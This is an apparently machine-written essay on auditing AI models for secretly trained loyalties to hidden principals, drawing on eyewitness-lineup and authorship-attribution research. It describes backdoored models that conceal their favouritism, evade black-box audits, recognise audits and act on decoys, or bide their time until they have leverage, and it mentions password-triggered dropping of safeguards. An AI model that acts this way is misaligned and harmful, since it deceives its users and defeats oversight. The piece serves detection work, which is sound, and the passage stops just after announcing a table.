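# Identifying a Model's Hidden Principal When the Right Candidate May Not Be on the List

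## Secret loyalties, candidate lists and police lineups

A secret loyalty is a tendency, deliberately trained into an AI model, to advance the interests of a particular person, company or state without the knowledge of the model's users, operators or auditors. That person, company or state is the model's principal. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) defines the term in roughly this way, and its examples of possible principals include an adversary state and an executive at an AI company. An auditor who suspects a secret loyalty wants to know whether the model has one and, if so, to whom.

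Suppose a port authority uses a language model to compare bids for cranes, and an engineer at the model's developer has trained it to favour Norrvik, a fictional crane manufacturer. The model does ordinary work on most days, but when Norrvik bids for a large contract, its comparison dwells on a rival's late deliveries and leaves out a gap in Norrvik's warranty. Every sentence in the comparison is true. If an official asks the model whether it prefers any bidder, it answers no.

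Secret loyalties differ from several similar problems. A developer may state openly in a model spec (the document that sets out how its model should behave) that the model favours the developer's own products, and customers and regulators can then read this and object. Emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in many other situations without anyone intending it, has no beneficiary to identify. Lamerton and Roger (2026) point out in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that a standard backdoor ties a fixed trigger to a fixed response, whereas a secret loyalty can have flexible conditions and effects that nobody specified in advance. Banerjee (2026), in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, sorts secret loyalties by how wide a range of situations activates them and by how far the model then chooses its own actions. The crane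 model's loyalty is active in a narrow range of situations, where the model has some freedom to choose what it does.

Outsiders can find it hard to judge whether anyone installed a tendency on purpose. In July 2025 users noticed that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes searched for Musk's views before answering controversial questions. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced the behaviour at the first attempt. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reported xAI's explanation that the model had inferred from its origins that it should align itself with the company or with Musk. By xAI's account, then, the behaviour was unintended and falls outside the definition.

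### Why auditors work from a list

Testing whether a model is loyal to Norrvik is easier than testing whether it has a hidden objective, because a hidden objective could be almost anything. The auditor can write a set of tenders in which Norrvik stands to gain, write the same tenders with another manufacturer in Norrvik's place, and compare the model's advice. For similar reasons, Kwon and colleagues think the existence of a specific principal gives defenders something to work with. Experiments by Lamerton and Roger offer some support. Their audits of models with an installed loyalty detected nothing until the auditors knew the principal's name, and not much even then.

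Naming the right party also matters for what happens after an audit. Banerjee argues that defenders who trace a loyalty to the party behind it can dismiss, prosecute or lock out that party, which makes a second attempt much harder. If an audit wrongly blames one of Norrvik's competitors, an innocent company is penalized and Norrvik keeps its model.

Suppose the auditor lists six crane manufacturers, scores the model's favouritism towards each and reports the highest scorer. This is closed-set identification, which assumes the right answer is on the list and chooses the best match. If Norrvik is not among the six, the auditor will still name one of them. Open-set identification adds a decision about whether the right answer is on the list, so the auditor can decline to name anyone.

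Researchers face this problem when they try to identify the language model behind a piece of software. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) describes a two-step solution for coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to write and run code. A classifier picks the registered model with the highest score. A separate detector then accepts or rejects that model, without changing the ranking, based on how strong the match is and how far it scores above the other models.

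The veto can also reject correct matches. *CAPTA* (2026) measured this trade-off on a similar task with 20 known models. When the experimenters set the system to wrongly reject 10% of known models instead of 1%, the share of unknown models it recognised as unknown rose from 79.7% to 94.5%, but its accuracy in identifying known models fell from 98.6% to 89.8%. An auditor of loyalties should expect a similar trade-off but cannot rely on these figures, because these systems identify models rather than principals and have a reference fingerprint, a record of characteristic behaviour, for every model on their list. Nobody has a reference sample of loyalty to Norrvik unless the auditor trains a model to provide one.

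A model under audit is secretly loyal to a principal on the candidate list, is secretly loyal to a principal who is not on the list, or has no secret loyalty. The value of the auditor's answer depends on which of these is true.

| State of the model | Audit names the true principal | Audit names another candidate | Audit names no one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal to a listed principal | Correct | Wrong party accused, true principal missed | Loyalty missed |
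| Loyal to an unlisted principal | Cannot happen | Wrong party accused, true principal missed | Correct about the list, but the loyalty remains |
| Not secretly loyal | Cannot happen | Wrong party accused | Correct |

Closed-set identification can be right only in the top row. Naming no one is correct in both lower rows, but it does not tell the auditor which of them applies. A port authority that took "no match" to mean "no loyalty" would keep using the Norrvik model.

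### The anatomy of a lineup

Police face much the same problem when they ask an eyewitness to pick out a culprit, because their suspect may be innocent. In a lineup, they show the witness one suspect and several fillers, people they know to be innocent. *The effects of lineup size on the processes underlying eyewitness decisions* (Menne, Winter and colleagues, 2023) reports that American police most often use five fillers and British police typically use eight, while the German recommendation is at least seven. A lineup is called culprit-present if the suspect is guilty and culprit-absent if the suspect is innocent.

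The witness can choose the suspect, choose a filler or reject the lineup, which means saying that the culprit is not there. In a culprit-present lineup, choosing the suspect is correct and the other two responses are errors. In a culprit-absent lineup, only rejection is correct, and one of the two possible errors is much more serious than the other. Pennekamp, Ramey and colleagues (2026), in *Does visual attention to diagnostic facial features predict eyewitness identification accuracy?*, call choosing a filler relatively harmless, since the police know that the filler is innocent and will not make an arrest. Choosing an innocent suspect is dangerous because it confirms what the police already suspected.

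So fillers do two jobs. They absorb guesses that would otherwise land on the suspect, and they expose a witness who is guessing. Menne and colleagues use a model of eyewitness decisions that makes the first job easy to calculate. In a culprit-absent lineup of *n* people, the probability that the witness chooses the innocent suspect is

(1 − *dA*) × [*b* + (1 − *b*) × *g* × 1/*n*]

Here *dA* is the probability that the witness detects the culprit's absence, *b* is the probability that a witness who has not detected it picks the suspect because the suspect stands out, and *g* is the probability that a witness who has done neither guesses. In an invented case with six people, nobody stands out (*b* = 0), and the witness cannot detect absence (*dA* = 0) and has a 60% tendency to guess (*g* = 0.6). The witness chooses the innocent suspect 10% of the time, chooses a filler 50% of the time, and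 rejects the lineup 40% of the time. If the suspect's photograph is conspicuous enough to raise *b* to 0.2, the suspect's risk rises from 10% to 28%, although the number of fillers has not changed.

Experimenters often estimate the risk to an innocent suspect more simply, by dividing the share of witnesses who choose anyone from a culprit-absent lineup by the number of people shown. *Eyewitness Lineup Identity (ELI) database* (2025) used this method to estimate a risk of 4.9% for lineups of six. The method assumes that the suspect does not stand out. Menne and colleagues warn that it may therefore understate the risk in real cases, where the suspect's photograph often comes from a different source than the fillers'.

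In real cases, nobody knows for certain which suspects are guilty, so nobody can fill in the whole table of outcomes. But police can count how often witnesses choose a filler, who is known to be innocent. *Injecting Science Into Police Lineups*, from the Association for Psychological Science (APS), gives figures from 11 field studies with 6,734 lineups. Witnesses chose the suspect in about 41% of the lineups, a filler in about 24% and no one in about 35%. So of the witnesses who chose anybody, about 37% chose a filler. Including fillers lets police calculate this minimum share of mistaken choices, though the true share may be higher because some of the suspects may also have been innocent.

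### From lineup to audit

The psychologist Gary Wells has long compared a lineup to an experiment. In the version APS reports, the investigator hypothesizes that the suspect did it, tests this by placing the suspect among people known to be innocent, and treats the witness's answer as data. An audit for a named principal has the same design, and most of its parts correspond to parts of a lineup.

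| Lineup | Audit |
|---|---|
| Culprit | True principal |
| Suspect | Candidate whom the auditor has reason to suspect |
| Fillers | Control candidates, to whom the model is known or safely presumed not to be loyal |
| Witness's memory | Behavioural scores, or activations inside the model |
| Witness's decision | Choice by the auditor or by a judge model |
| Rejecting the lineup | Naming no candidate |
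| Culprit-absent lineup | Model loyal to someone outside the list |

A behavioural score measures how much the model's conduct favours a candidate, such as how often the crane model recommends Norrvik over an equivalent bidder. Activations are the numbers the network computes internally as it processes a text, and an auditor with access to them can look for signs that the model treats one name differently from others. Either kind of evidence corresponds to a witness's memory, because it can be strong or weak and does not by itself settle whether to name anyone. Researchers have to infer from witnesses' choices how much memory and willingness to choose each contributed, but an auditor can save the scores and later apply a stricter rule to them.

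A second language model, called a judge model, often reads the transcripts and decides whether they show the loyalty. Judge models can be biased towards finding one, much as some witnesses are a little too ready to pick someone from a lineup. When Lamerton and Roger compared their judge with human labels on 50 conversations, the two disagreed on five, and in all five the judge reported a loyalty that the human did not.

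The last row of the table matches only one of the two situations in which an audit should name no one, the one where the model is secretly loyal to someone who is not on the list. Police hold a lineup because a crime has taken place, so there is a culprit somewhere even when the suspect is innocent. An audit may begin without any such event, and the model may have no secret loyalty at all. That second situation has no real counterpart in a lineup, so experiments with culprit-absent lineups cannot show how often an auditor should expect it.

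An auditor has one large advantage over the police, because a model with fixed weights and no stored memory of earlier conversations can take the same test many times from the same starting state. When a witness views a second lineup with the same suspect, it partly tests their memory of the first. The model's answers still vary, because the software usually picks words with some randomness. Willison noted that the same question to Grok 4 led to a search for Musk's views in some runs and for Grok's own earlier statements in another. Repeating the test averages out this noise, but it doesn't make up for a badly chosen question. If a loyalty affects only large contracts, a thousand runs on small ones will not reveal it.

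Repetition also doesn't help if the model is acting strategically. A model that recognised the audit could favour nobody in every run, or favour a decoy. Lineup research mostly concerns witnesses who are trying to give the right answer, while a secretly loyal model is more like an accomplice under questioning, so the error rates of honest witnesses are no guide to a model that is trying to mislead. Banerjee expects that a secretly loyal model would do best to behave well for a long time and act only once it had the leverage to secure its principal's position. It is uncertain how soon auditors will encounter such strategic behaviour. The models that Lamerton and Roger built stayed quiet without any strategy, because their training included examples of refusing in situations that merely resembled the right one.

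A lineup has one suspect, but an audit usually has many. Banerjee, who proposes listing the possible principals and testing them, counts about 25 of high priority and 500 to 2,000 more if technical insiders at the AI companies are included. If the auditor puts 25 real suspects in a single list with no controls, every choice falls on a suspect, so the auditor cannot tell from the choice alone that it is wrong. Police guidelines on crimes with several culprits are scarce, but *Detection of culprit presence in multiple-culprit crimes* (2026) reports that most of the existing ones recommend a separate lineup for each suspect, with the Dutch manual as an exception. An auditor can likewise give each candidate a separate set of controls, but the risk of at least one false accusation grows with the number of tests. If none of the 25 candidates were the principal, and each test independently carried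 the 4.9% risk estimated for a six-person lineup, the audit would still accuse at least one of them about 72% of the time.

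## Why comparing candidates names someone even when the right one is missing

The risk of a false accusation depends on how often people choose someone when the right answer is missing. In 1993 Gary Wells published an experiment that tested this by removing the culprit from a lineup and changing nothing else.

### Taking the culprit away

Wells and his colleagues staged a crime for 200 witnesses, one at a time. They told every witness that the culprit might not be in the lineup, and they let witnesses choose no one. Half saw the culprit among five fillers, and the other half saw only the same five fillers. APS reports the results, which Wells presented in an award address.

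| Response | Culprit present | Culprit removed |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the culprit | 54% | Not possible |
| Chose a filler | 25% | 68% |
| Rejected the lineup | 21% | 32% |

When the culprit was missing from the lineup, rejections rose from 21% to 32%. They should have risen to 75% if the 54% of witnesses who picked the culprit when he was present had all recognised him, because without him such witnesses would have recognised nobody. Instead, the share who picked fillers rose by 43 percentage points. If the two groups of witnesses were otherwise alike, about four in five of those who would have chosen the culprit chose an innocent person when he was missing.

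Each group had 100 witnesses, so sampling error alone could put the true rise in rejections anywhere from about zero to 23 points. Even at 23 points, fewer than half of the witnesses who would have picked the culprit would have noticed that he was missing.

When the culprit was removed, the filler who was already the most popular gained more than the other four combined. He went from 13% to 38%, while the others together went from 12% to 30%. Most witnesses who would have picked the culprit seem to have picked the next-best match instead, and for many of them that was the same man.

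The result shows that validating a procedure only on cases where the right answer is available can miss a serious flaw. The witnesses in the first group did fairly well, but an observer could not have told from their choices that most of the successful ones would have named somebody even if the right person had been missing. An audit that correctly names a listed principal might also have named someone if that principal had not been listed, so deleting a known principal from the list is a useful check.

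Wells had already proposed an explanation in 1984. He thought witnesses tend to make relative judgments, choosing whoever looks most like the culprit compared with the other people in the lineup. One face always fits best, so a purely relative judgment can never end in "none of these". In an absolute judgment, the witness compares each face with memory and accepts it only if the match is good enough by itself. On Wells's account, the witnesses who moved to a filler when the culprit was removed were choosing whoever looked most like the culprit among the people left.

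Closed-set identification is a relative judgment by design, so Wells's account describes it exactly. The account needs some qualification when applied to witnesses. Flowe and Ebbesen (2006), in *The Effect of Lineup Member Similarity on Recognition Accuracy*, point out that witnesses who see all the faces at once reject about half of lineups across laboratory and archival studies. People who simply picked the best available face would hardly ever reject a lineup, so witnesses must be applying some criterion, even if it is lax.

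### An absolute rule can make the same mistake

Wells's result can be explained without relative judgment if witnesses have a criterion. *Conducting an Eyewitness Lineup* (Gronlund, Mickes and colleagues, 2015) describes a reply in which Steven Clark and Scott Gronlund closely reproduced the figures with a simulated witness that made only absolute judgments.

Their simulation used WITNESS, a computer model that Clark had published in 2003. WITNESS represents each face as a string of numbers that stand for its features, and the witness's memory as an imperfect copy of the culprit's string. It calculates how closely each lineup member matches this memory and then applies a decision rule. Yang, Burke and Healy (2025), in *A multi-item signal detection theory model for eyewitness identification*, give the names of its two basic rules:

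- BEST: choose the closest match if that match exceeds a criterion.
- DIFF: choose the closest match if it beats the second closest by more than a criterion.

BEST is an absolute rule and DIFF a relative one. WITNESS can also mix them, by calculating

evidence = *w* × best + (1 − *w*) × (best − second best)

and choosing the closest match if the evidence exceeds the criterion. Setting *w* to 1 gives the pure BEST rule, and setting it to 0 gives the pure DIFF rule.

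When two people in the lineup exceed the criterion, the simulated witness under BEST picks the one with the higher score, who is usually the culprit. If the culprit is removed, the runner-up has the highest score and still exceeds the criterion, so the witness shifts to that filler.

In a made-up example, the culprit matches the witness's memory with a score of 80, and the closest filler scores 60. If the culprit is removed, the outcome depends on the criterion and, under DIFF, also on the other fillers' scores.

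| Rule | Culprit present | Culprit removed, next filler at 30 | Culprit removed, next filler at 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEST, criterion 50 | Culprit | Closest filler | Closest filler |
| BEST, criterion 70 | Culprit | No one | No one |
| DIFF, criterion 15 | Culprit (gap 20) | Closest filler (gap 30) | No one (gap 5) |

With a low threshold, the absolute rule fails in both lineups. The relative rule gets one of them right, because two fillers with similar scores leave no clear winner. In the other, it picks an innocent filler by a larger margin than it had picked the culprit. An auditor who treated the margin over the runner-up as a measure of confidence would therefore be more confident after the culprit was removed than before.

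A threshold protects an audit only if it is higher than the score the best wrong candidate is likely to reach. The auditor can't determine that score from a list that includes the right candidate.

### Which rule do witnesses use?

Lineup choices alone rarely settle this. In *Revisiting absolute and relative judgments in the WITNESS model*, Fife, Perry and Gronlund (2013) found that WITNESS could often fit the same choices with almost any mixture of the two rules, as long as the criterion was adjusted to compensate. In one example, a pure DIFF rule with a criterion of 0.025 and a pure BEST rule with a criterion of about 0.08 fitted the same results about equally well.

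They did find conditions in which pure DIFF was clearly worse. In the simulated case that most favoured absolute judgment, BEST identified the guilty suspect 37% of the time and an innocent one 7% of the time. At the same 7% error rate, DIFF identified the guilty suspect only 22% of the time. But a mixed rule that put just a quarter of its weight on the best match's absolute fit performed almost as well as pure BEST. The faces were simulated, so the same weight may not suit audits, but an auditor can choose the weight.

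Gronlund contributed to all of these criticisms. A separate group, Smith, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Absolute-judgment models better predict eyewitness decision-making than do relative-judgment models*, looked for situations where the two rules predict opposite behaviour. When the fillers do not look much like the culprit, the best match in a culprit-absent lineup tends to be weak, so an absolute judge should reject the lineup more often. But the best match is also likely to stand out, so a relative judge should reject the lineup less often. Witnesses rejected these lineups more often, and with more confidence. They also rejected lineups more often when the suspect stood out than when the lineup was fair. However, witnesses who chose a suspect who stood out were more confident than those who chose a suspect from a fair lineup, which favours the relative account. Smith and colleagues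 conclude that purely relative models are not viable.

Flowe and Ebbesen earlier found the opposite pattern of rejections. When a close lookalike replaced the culprit, people who saw all the faces together rejected 39% of lineups with dissimilar fillers and 44% of lineups with similar ones. When the faces appeared one at a time, the figures were 40% and 57%. They argue that dissimilar fillers lead witnesses to lower their criterion for identifying someone. The study used hairless computer composites as faces and gave each participant 12 tests. Either of these might explain the disagreement, but nobody has shown that it does.

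Their repetition of the removal test bears more directly on Wells's explanation. If comparing faces side by side caused the shift to fillers, the shift should shrink when witnesses see the faces one at a time. It was equally large in both formats, and Flowe and Ebbesen report that an earlier study by Clark and Sherrie Davey found the same. Witnesses may still compare a face with others they have just seen, but side-by-side comparison does not appear to be necessary for the shift.

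Telling witnesses how to judge makes little difference either. Moreland (2015), in *Decision Processes in Eyewitness Identification*, told some participants to use an absolute rule and others a relative one. Those told to use the relative rule were slightly more accurate. Baldassari, Mah and Lindsay (2019), in *Relative Vs. Absolute Judgment Strategies in Lineup Decision Making*, found similar rates of correct and false identifications across four experiments, whichever strategy they asked participants to use. We can't easily tell how faithfully people followed the instructions, but neither study supports the idea that comparison by itself harms a witness's judgment.

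Comparison may even help. John Wixted and Laura Mickes have proposed that seeing several faces together lets a witness discount the features they share. If everyone in the lineup has brown hair, brown hair is no evidence against any of them. An auditor can use comparison in much the same way. If the crane model praises every large manufacturer, its praise for any one of them means little, and the auditor can discover this only by testing others. Comparison can show which candidate fits best, but not whether that candidate fits well.

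### The runner-up is not a random guess

Some versions of relative judgment theory treat a relative choice as a guess. On this view, a witness who doesn't recognise the culprit has no basis for choosing and can pick him only by luck. Menne and colleagues' formula for the risk to an innocent suspect rests on a similar assumption, since it divides guesses equally among everyone in the lineup.

McAdoo and Gronlund (2016), in *Relative judgment theory and the mediation of facial recognition*, tested the assumption with a ranking task. They showed 53 students 100 faces, half once and half three times. The students then saw sets of three faces, each containing one from the first stage, and ranked the three by how likely they were to have seen each one before.

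The informative trials were those in which a student failed to rank the right face first. If students who failed to recognize the right face were only guessing, it would come second half the time and third half the time, however often they had seen it. It came second 55% of the time when the student had seen it once and 62% when they had seen it three times. A second experiment, with 115 students, used photographs in which the expression and clothing had changed between study and test, which is closer to what a real witness experiences. The corresponding figures were 57% and 61%.

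Students who missed the right face therefore still had some information about it, and more when they had studied it more. McAdoo and Gronlund conclude that witnesses' weaker choices rest on weak evidence, although the theory had assumed they rest on none. They caution that the effect was smaller in the second experiment, that some students' rankings did look like guesswork, and that another model with distinct memory states had fitted earlier ranking data about as well. The students also knew that every set contained a face they had seen, so the experiments do not show what people do when the right face is missing.

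In Wells's experiment, if the witnesses who would have picked the missing culprit had guessed blindly, each of the five fillers should have gained about nine points, but one gained 25. Such witnesses mainly choose whoever most resembles the culprit, so an innocent suspect who looks like him runs a much higher risk of being picked than the formula's even split suggests.

In an audit, the wrong name will therefore often be plausible. If Norrvik is not on the list, the crane model's behaviour may point to Brackwell, another fictional manufacturer, whose cranes suit the same ports and win on the same criteria. Researchers have already seen an installed loyalty to one politician extend to similar politicians. A plausible wrong answer is harder to catch than an absurd one because investigators will find reasons to believe it.

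Literary scholars have the same trouble when they identify authors by style. *Bootstrapping Delta* gives the example of *Wuthering Heights*, Emily Brontë's only novel. A scholar who compares it with other English novels has no second novel by Emily to match it with, but the method will still produce a most likely author, perhaps one of her sisters.

### How a wrong candidate reaches 97%

Schaalje, Fields and colleagues (2011), in *Extended nearest shrunken centroid classification*, deliberately ran a test of this kind with an author who was clearly not among the candidates. They ran the 51 *Federalist* papers by Alexander Hamilton through a standard classifier that chose among five men connected with early Mormonism: Joseph Smith, Sidney Rigdon, Solomon Spalding, Oliver Cowdery and Parley Pratt. Rigdon's earlier and later writings counted as separate candidates. The classifier compared 130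 features of style, such as the frequency of certain common words.

The method attributed 28 of Hamilton's 51 papers to Rigdon, 12 to Pratt and 11 to Cowdery, in some cases with a probability as high as 0.9999. All 51 attributions were wrong, because Hamilton was not among the candidates and the method had to choose one of them. Schaalje and colleagues were taking a side in a dispute, since they were answering a 2008 study of who wrote the Book of Mormon, but the Hamilton test does not depend on who was right about that.

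A correct calculation can give a probability of 0.9999 to a man who had nothing to do with the text, because the probabilities have to add up to 1 over a list that leaves out the right candidate.

An auditor could easily do the same sum. Suppose the auditor has 50 answers from the crane model, each recommending one bidder, and five manufacturers on the list. For each manufacturer, the auditor works out how probable the 50 answers would be if the model were loyal to it. The logarithm of that probability is the log-likelihood, and values closer to zero mean a better fit. If the five candidates start out equally probable, the probability of candidate *i* after seeing the answers is

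P(*i*) = exp(*Lᵢ*) / [exp(*L₁*) + exp(*L₂*) + exp(*L₃*) + exp(*L₄*) + exp(*L₅*)]

where *L* is the log-likelihood.

| Listed candidate | Log-likelihood | Likelihood relative to Brackwell | Probability over the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brackwell | −100 | 1 | 96.7% |
| Second manufacturer | −104 | 0.018 | 1.8% |
| Third manufacturer | −105 | 0.007 | 0.7% |
| Fourth manufacturer | −105 | 0.007 | 0.7% |
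| Fifth manufacturer | −106 | 0.002 | 0.2% |

The auditor reports that the model is loyal to Brackwell with a probability of about 97%. But the model is actually loyal to Norrvik, which is not on the list and would have had a log-likelihood of −60. The answers are exp(40) times (more than 200 million billion times) as probable under loyalty to Norrvik as under loyalty to Brackwell. If the auditor had included Norrvik with a starting probability of only one in a billion, the combined probability of the five listed candidates would have fallen to about one in a billion.

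The 97% doesn't reflect how badly Brackwell fits, because dividing by the total over the list keeps only the differences between candidates. If every log-likelihood in the table were 900 lower, the numerator and denominator in the formula would shrink by the same factor, and Brackwell would still get 96.7%.

Those differences can be tiny. A log-likelihood of −100 over 50 answers means that the Brackwell hypothesis gave a typical answer a probability of about 13.5%. The second manufacturer's figure is 12.5%, and Norrvik's would have been about 30%. Brackwell is a poor explanation and only slightly better than the second manufacturer, but over 50 answers that slight advantage compounds into near certainty.

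Collecting more answers makes this worse. If the auditor doubled the number of answers and the candidates kept fitting them at the same rates, Brackwell's probability would rise from 96.7% to 99.96%. More data helps to find the best candidate on the list, but if the right candidate is missing, it also makes the auditor more confident in a wrong answer.

A comparison with chance would have exposed this wrong name. If each tender had five bidders, picking among them at random would give a log-likelihood of about −80, which makes the answers some 300 million times more likely under chance than under loyalty to Brackwell. Schaalje and colleagues recommend a similar check before using a closed-set classifier, which is to plot the disputed texts alongside the candidates' known writings and see whether they lie near each other. Hamilton's papers lay well apart from those of all the candidates. Neither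 check would catch every wrong name, because a manufacturer that closely resembled Norrvik might explain the answers much better than chance and still not be the principal.

### Longer lists

Instead of comparing candidates, an auditor might test each one separately and name anyone who passes a fixed threshold. This absolute rule can end with no one named. When the right candidate is missing, how often that happens depends on the length of the list.

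Suppose a candidate who is not the principal passes the threshold only 5% of the time. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* such candidates passes is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. That is about 23% for five candidates, about 72% for 25 (the same as for 25 separate lineups), and more than 99% for 100.

If the scores of innocent candidates follow a bell curve, the highest of 25 will on average be about two standard deviations above the mean. The top candidate's score is therefore ordinary for the highest of 25, even though it would seem unusual to anyone who looked at that candidate alone.

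Real candidates are unlikely to be fully independent. A crane model biased toward large European firms will score all of them higher. This overlap usually lowers the chance of a false naming below 72%, but when one occurs, several candidates are likely to pass at once. With or without overlap, the average number of innocent candidates that pass is 5% of 25, or 1.25 per audit.

A longer list is more likely to include Norrvik, but each added name is another chance of a false match. If an auditor followed Banerjee's suggestion and added 500 technical insiders at AI companies, a 5% threshold would flag about 25 innocent people on average. A stricter threshold that accounts for the length of the list can reduce that number, but the auditor will then miss more of the weaker loyalties.

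## Drawing up the candidate list and estimating what it misses

An auditor can keep the list short only if few parties could plausibly be the principal, and Dave Banerjee argues in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* that few could. Somebody has to install a secret loyalty, and he thinks the principals worth worrying about are senior officials in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, senior officials in the United States and allied countries, and the leaders of AI companies. He counts about 25 high-priority principals in these groups. The other 500 to 2,000 principals are technical insiders with access to the training infrastructure.

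Banerjee also expects secret loyalties to require fairly specific and predictable misbehaviour, so an auditor can guess which situations to test as well as which names.

But a list short enough to test can still leave out the principal. The figure of 25 depends on how the auditor counts. Four adversary states, several allied governments and half a dozen AI companies fill most of the places if each gets one or two names. With so few names each, the list has room for a head of state, but perhaps not for an intelligence chief who runs the operation for his own ends.

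### Who is missing

Norrvik would not be on either version of the list. Banerjee is mainly concerned with loyalties that could help a small group seize power, and Norrvik, a crane manufacturer, is not trying to do that. The engineer who trained the crane model would be among the insiders, but a test for loyalty to the engineer would find nothing, because the model favours Norrvik. Access to training shows who could have installed a loyalty, but that person may have been working for someone else.

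Investors can gain from a model's advice without working on the model, and contractors may supply its training data or adapt it for a customer. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* includes misaligned AI systems among the possible attackers, along with foreign powers, company insiders and combinations of these. A list of only people and states would miss an AI system that had installed a loyalty in the model for its own benefit.

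A hidden principal can be whoever holds a particular role, rather than a named person. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) tested eight frontier models and reports that a model's place in an organisation can bias its recommendations towards its supervisor's personal interests, even without instructions to favour them. This bias counts as a secret loyalty only if someone installed it deliberately, but an attacker could install a similar loyalty, for instance to whoever chairs the port authority. An auditor who swapped names but kept the job titles the same would miss it. To find it, the auditor has to list the role as a candidate and compare how the model treats the same person in and out of that role.

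Banerjee mentions a related case, a model that drops its safeguards for anyone who supplies a password. Such a model serves whoever holds the password, and testing names will not reveal who that is.

Testing a group's members individually can miss a loyalty to the group. If the crane model slightly favours all eight firms in a trade association, each firm may score too low for the auditor to name it, although their combined score would stand out. The auditor can deal with this by listing the association as a candidate. An unknown faction inside a government or company is harder to account for, because the auditor does not know to list it.

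### The right type but the wrong individual

Sometimes the list omits the principal but includes someone similar. Judging by the models Lamerton and Roger trained, this can go wrong in two opposite ways.

Their main models were trained on examples of refusing to act for other politicians. In tests, these models acted for the wrong politician in at most one of 100 conversations. An auditor who had listed a close ally of the true principal, but not the principal, would have found almost no sign of a hidden loyalty and might have cleared the model.

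Another model had no such examples in its training, and it acted for other politicians in 19 of 100 conversations. Lamerton and Roger think the true figure may be nearer 13, because their judge model reported some loyalties that were not there. The model mostly did this for politicians who resembled its principal. It did so in 9 of 17 conversations about one of them (53%) and in none of 11 about another. If the candidate list had contained only these eight other politicians, the first would clearly have looked most like the principal. The model also showed the behaviour in 39 of 100 conversations where the user expressed extreme views against its principal, so an audit might have implicated one of the principal's opponents.

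Listing several individuals of each type helps an auditor notice that a loyalty has spread, but it does not show whether the source is on the list. The true principal scored 77% in the same set of tests. If that name had been missing from the list, the auditor could not have known that another name would score above 53%.

### Building the list and fixing it

An auditor can look for candidates by asking who had a motive, who had access to the training and who would benefit from a change in the model's behaviour. These questions lead to different names. Banerjee gives senior executives high priority mainly because of their access, since they can reach the training infrastructure, obtain versions of a model without its usual safeguards and bypass monitoring. He also expects attackers to direct an AI research system to do the technical work, so an auditor could also find names in the logs of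 chats with that system.

Asking who would benefit means starting from where the model is used. For the crane model, an invented list might begin like this.

| Candidate | Possible motive | Possible route to the training | What the model could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norrvik | Win large contracts | An engineer at the developer | Leave out gaps in Norrvik's warranty |
| Brackwell | Win the same contracts | A firm that supplies training data | Dwell on rivals' late deliveries |
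| An investor in both firms | Raise the value of the shares | A seat on the developer's board | Steer contracts to either firm |
| A foreign government | Gain influence over ports | Hackers or a recruited insider | Recommend equipment with remote access |
| Whoever chairs the port authority | Keep the job | The contractor that adapts the model | Defend the chair's past decisions |

An auditor who required evidence of all three would make the list too narrow, because an investor may have undiscovered access to the training. It makes more sense to give each candidate a starting probability that reflects the evidence, and to set aside an explicit share of the probability for "someone else".

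The auditor should finalise the list before seeing any scores. Suppose the auditor reads a thousand transcripts, notices a lot of praise for Brackwell, adds Brackwell to the list and then scores the same transcripts. Brackwell will score well because the praise that put it on the list also raises its score. Police can make the same mistake. *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field* (Wixted and Mickes, 2025) discusses the concern that police may select a suspect because he resembles a publicised photograph. He will then tend to stand out in the lineup even if he is innocent.

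An auditor who finds a new name in the transcripts can still add it to a dated second version of the list and test it on new conversations. The auditor should also record any deletions, because dropping low-scoring candidates without a record hides how many were tested and therefore how many chances there were for a false match.

### The cost of breadth

A loyalty may appear only under certain activation conditions, such as a large contract, so the auditor has to test each candidate under each plausible condition. Lamerton and Roger give 20 conversations as an example of what each pair might need, run by an automated auditing tool called Petri. With ten conditions, the totals are:

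- 25 candidates × 10 conditions × 20 conversations = 5,000
- 2,000 candidates × 10 conditions × 20 conversations = 400,000

Lamerton and Roger consider a brute-force search prohibitive even for a moderately broad set of possibilities. A large AI company might be able to afford 400,000 automated conversations, but if a judge model wrongly flagged only 1% of them, people would have to read 4,000 transcripts to rule out these false positives.

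Twenty conversations may also be too few. Lamerton and Roger trained three models on data that mixed the examples teaching the loyalty with many more harmless ones. All three models showed the loyalty in more than half of the researchers' own test conversations. But when Petri ran 20 conversations with the right principal and condition, one model showed it three times and the other two never did.

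A quick first pass would save money. Running two conversations per pair for 2,000 candidates, then 20 fresh ones per pair for the top 100, would take 60,000 conversations instead of 400,000. But if the right pair produces the behaviour 40% of the time, there is a 36% chance that neither of its first two conversations will show it. If the pair produces it only 5% of the time, that chance rises to about 90%.

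The list of conditions can be incomplete too. If the right principal and the right condition each have an 80% chance of being on their lists, and the two are independent, the sweep has a 64% chance of including the right pair. Adding candidate principals doesn't make up for a missing condition. Lamerton and Roger suggest ranking candidates by threat and pruning conditions that are close in meaning, which reduces the number of conversations but relies on the auditor's judgment about what to leave out.

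### How much a named candidate is worth

Coverage is the probability that the true principal, if there is one, is on the list. Suppose that before the audit there is a 90% chance that the model has no secret loyalty, a 6% chance that it is secretly loyal to a listed principal and a 4% chance that it is secretly loyal to an unlisted one. Coverage is then 60%, because listed principals account for 6 of the 10 percentage points assigned to a secret loyalty.

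Suppose too that the procedure names the right candidate 60% of the time and a wrong one 5% of the time when the principal is on the list. It names someone 20% of the time when the principal is not on the list, and 5% of the time when there is no loyalty. The expected results of 1,000 such audits are as follows.

| State of the model | Audits | Right name | Wrong name | No name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
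| Loyal to a listed principal | 60 | 36 | 3 | 21 |
| Loyal to an unlisted principal | 40 | 0 | 8 | 32 |
| Not secretly loyal | 900 | 0 | 45 | 855 |
| Total | 1,000 | 36 | 56 | 908 |

The procedure names someone in 92 audits and is right in 36 of them, or about 39%. Most of the mistakes come from models with no loyalty at all, because there are so many of them. If investigators already knew from other evidence, such as tampered training data, that the model was secretly loyal to someone, the third row would no longer apply, and the named candidate would be right in 36 of 47 cases, or about 77%.

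An investigation that names no one lowers the probability of a secret loyalty only from 10% to about 6%. In 32 of the 53 loyalties it misses, the principal was never on the list.

The next table varies coverage and keeps everything else the same.

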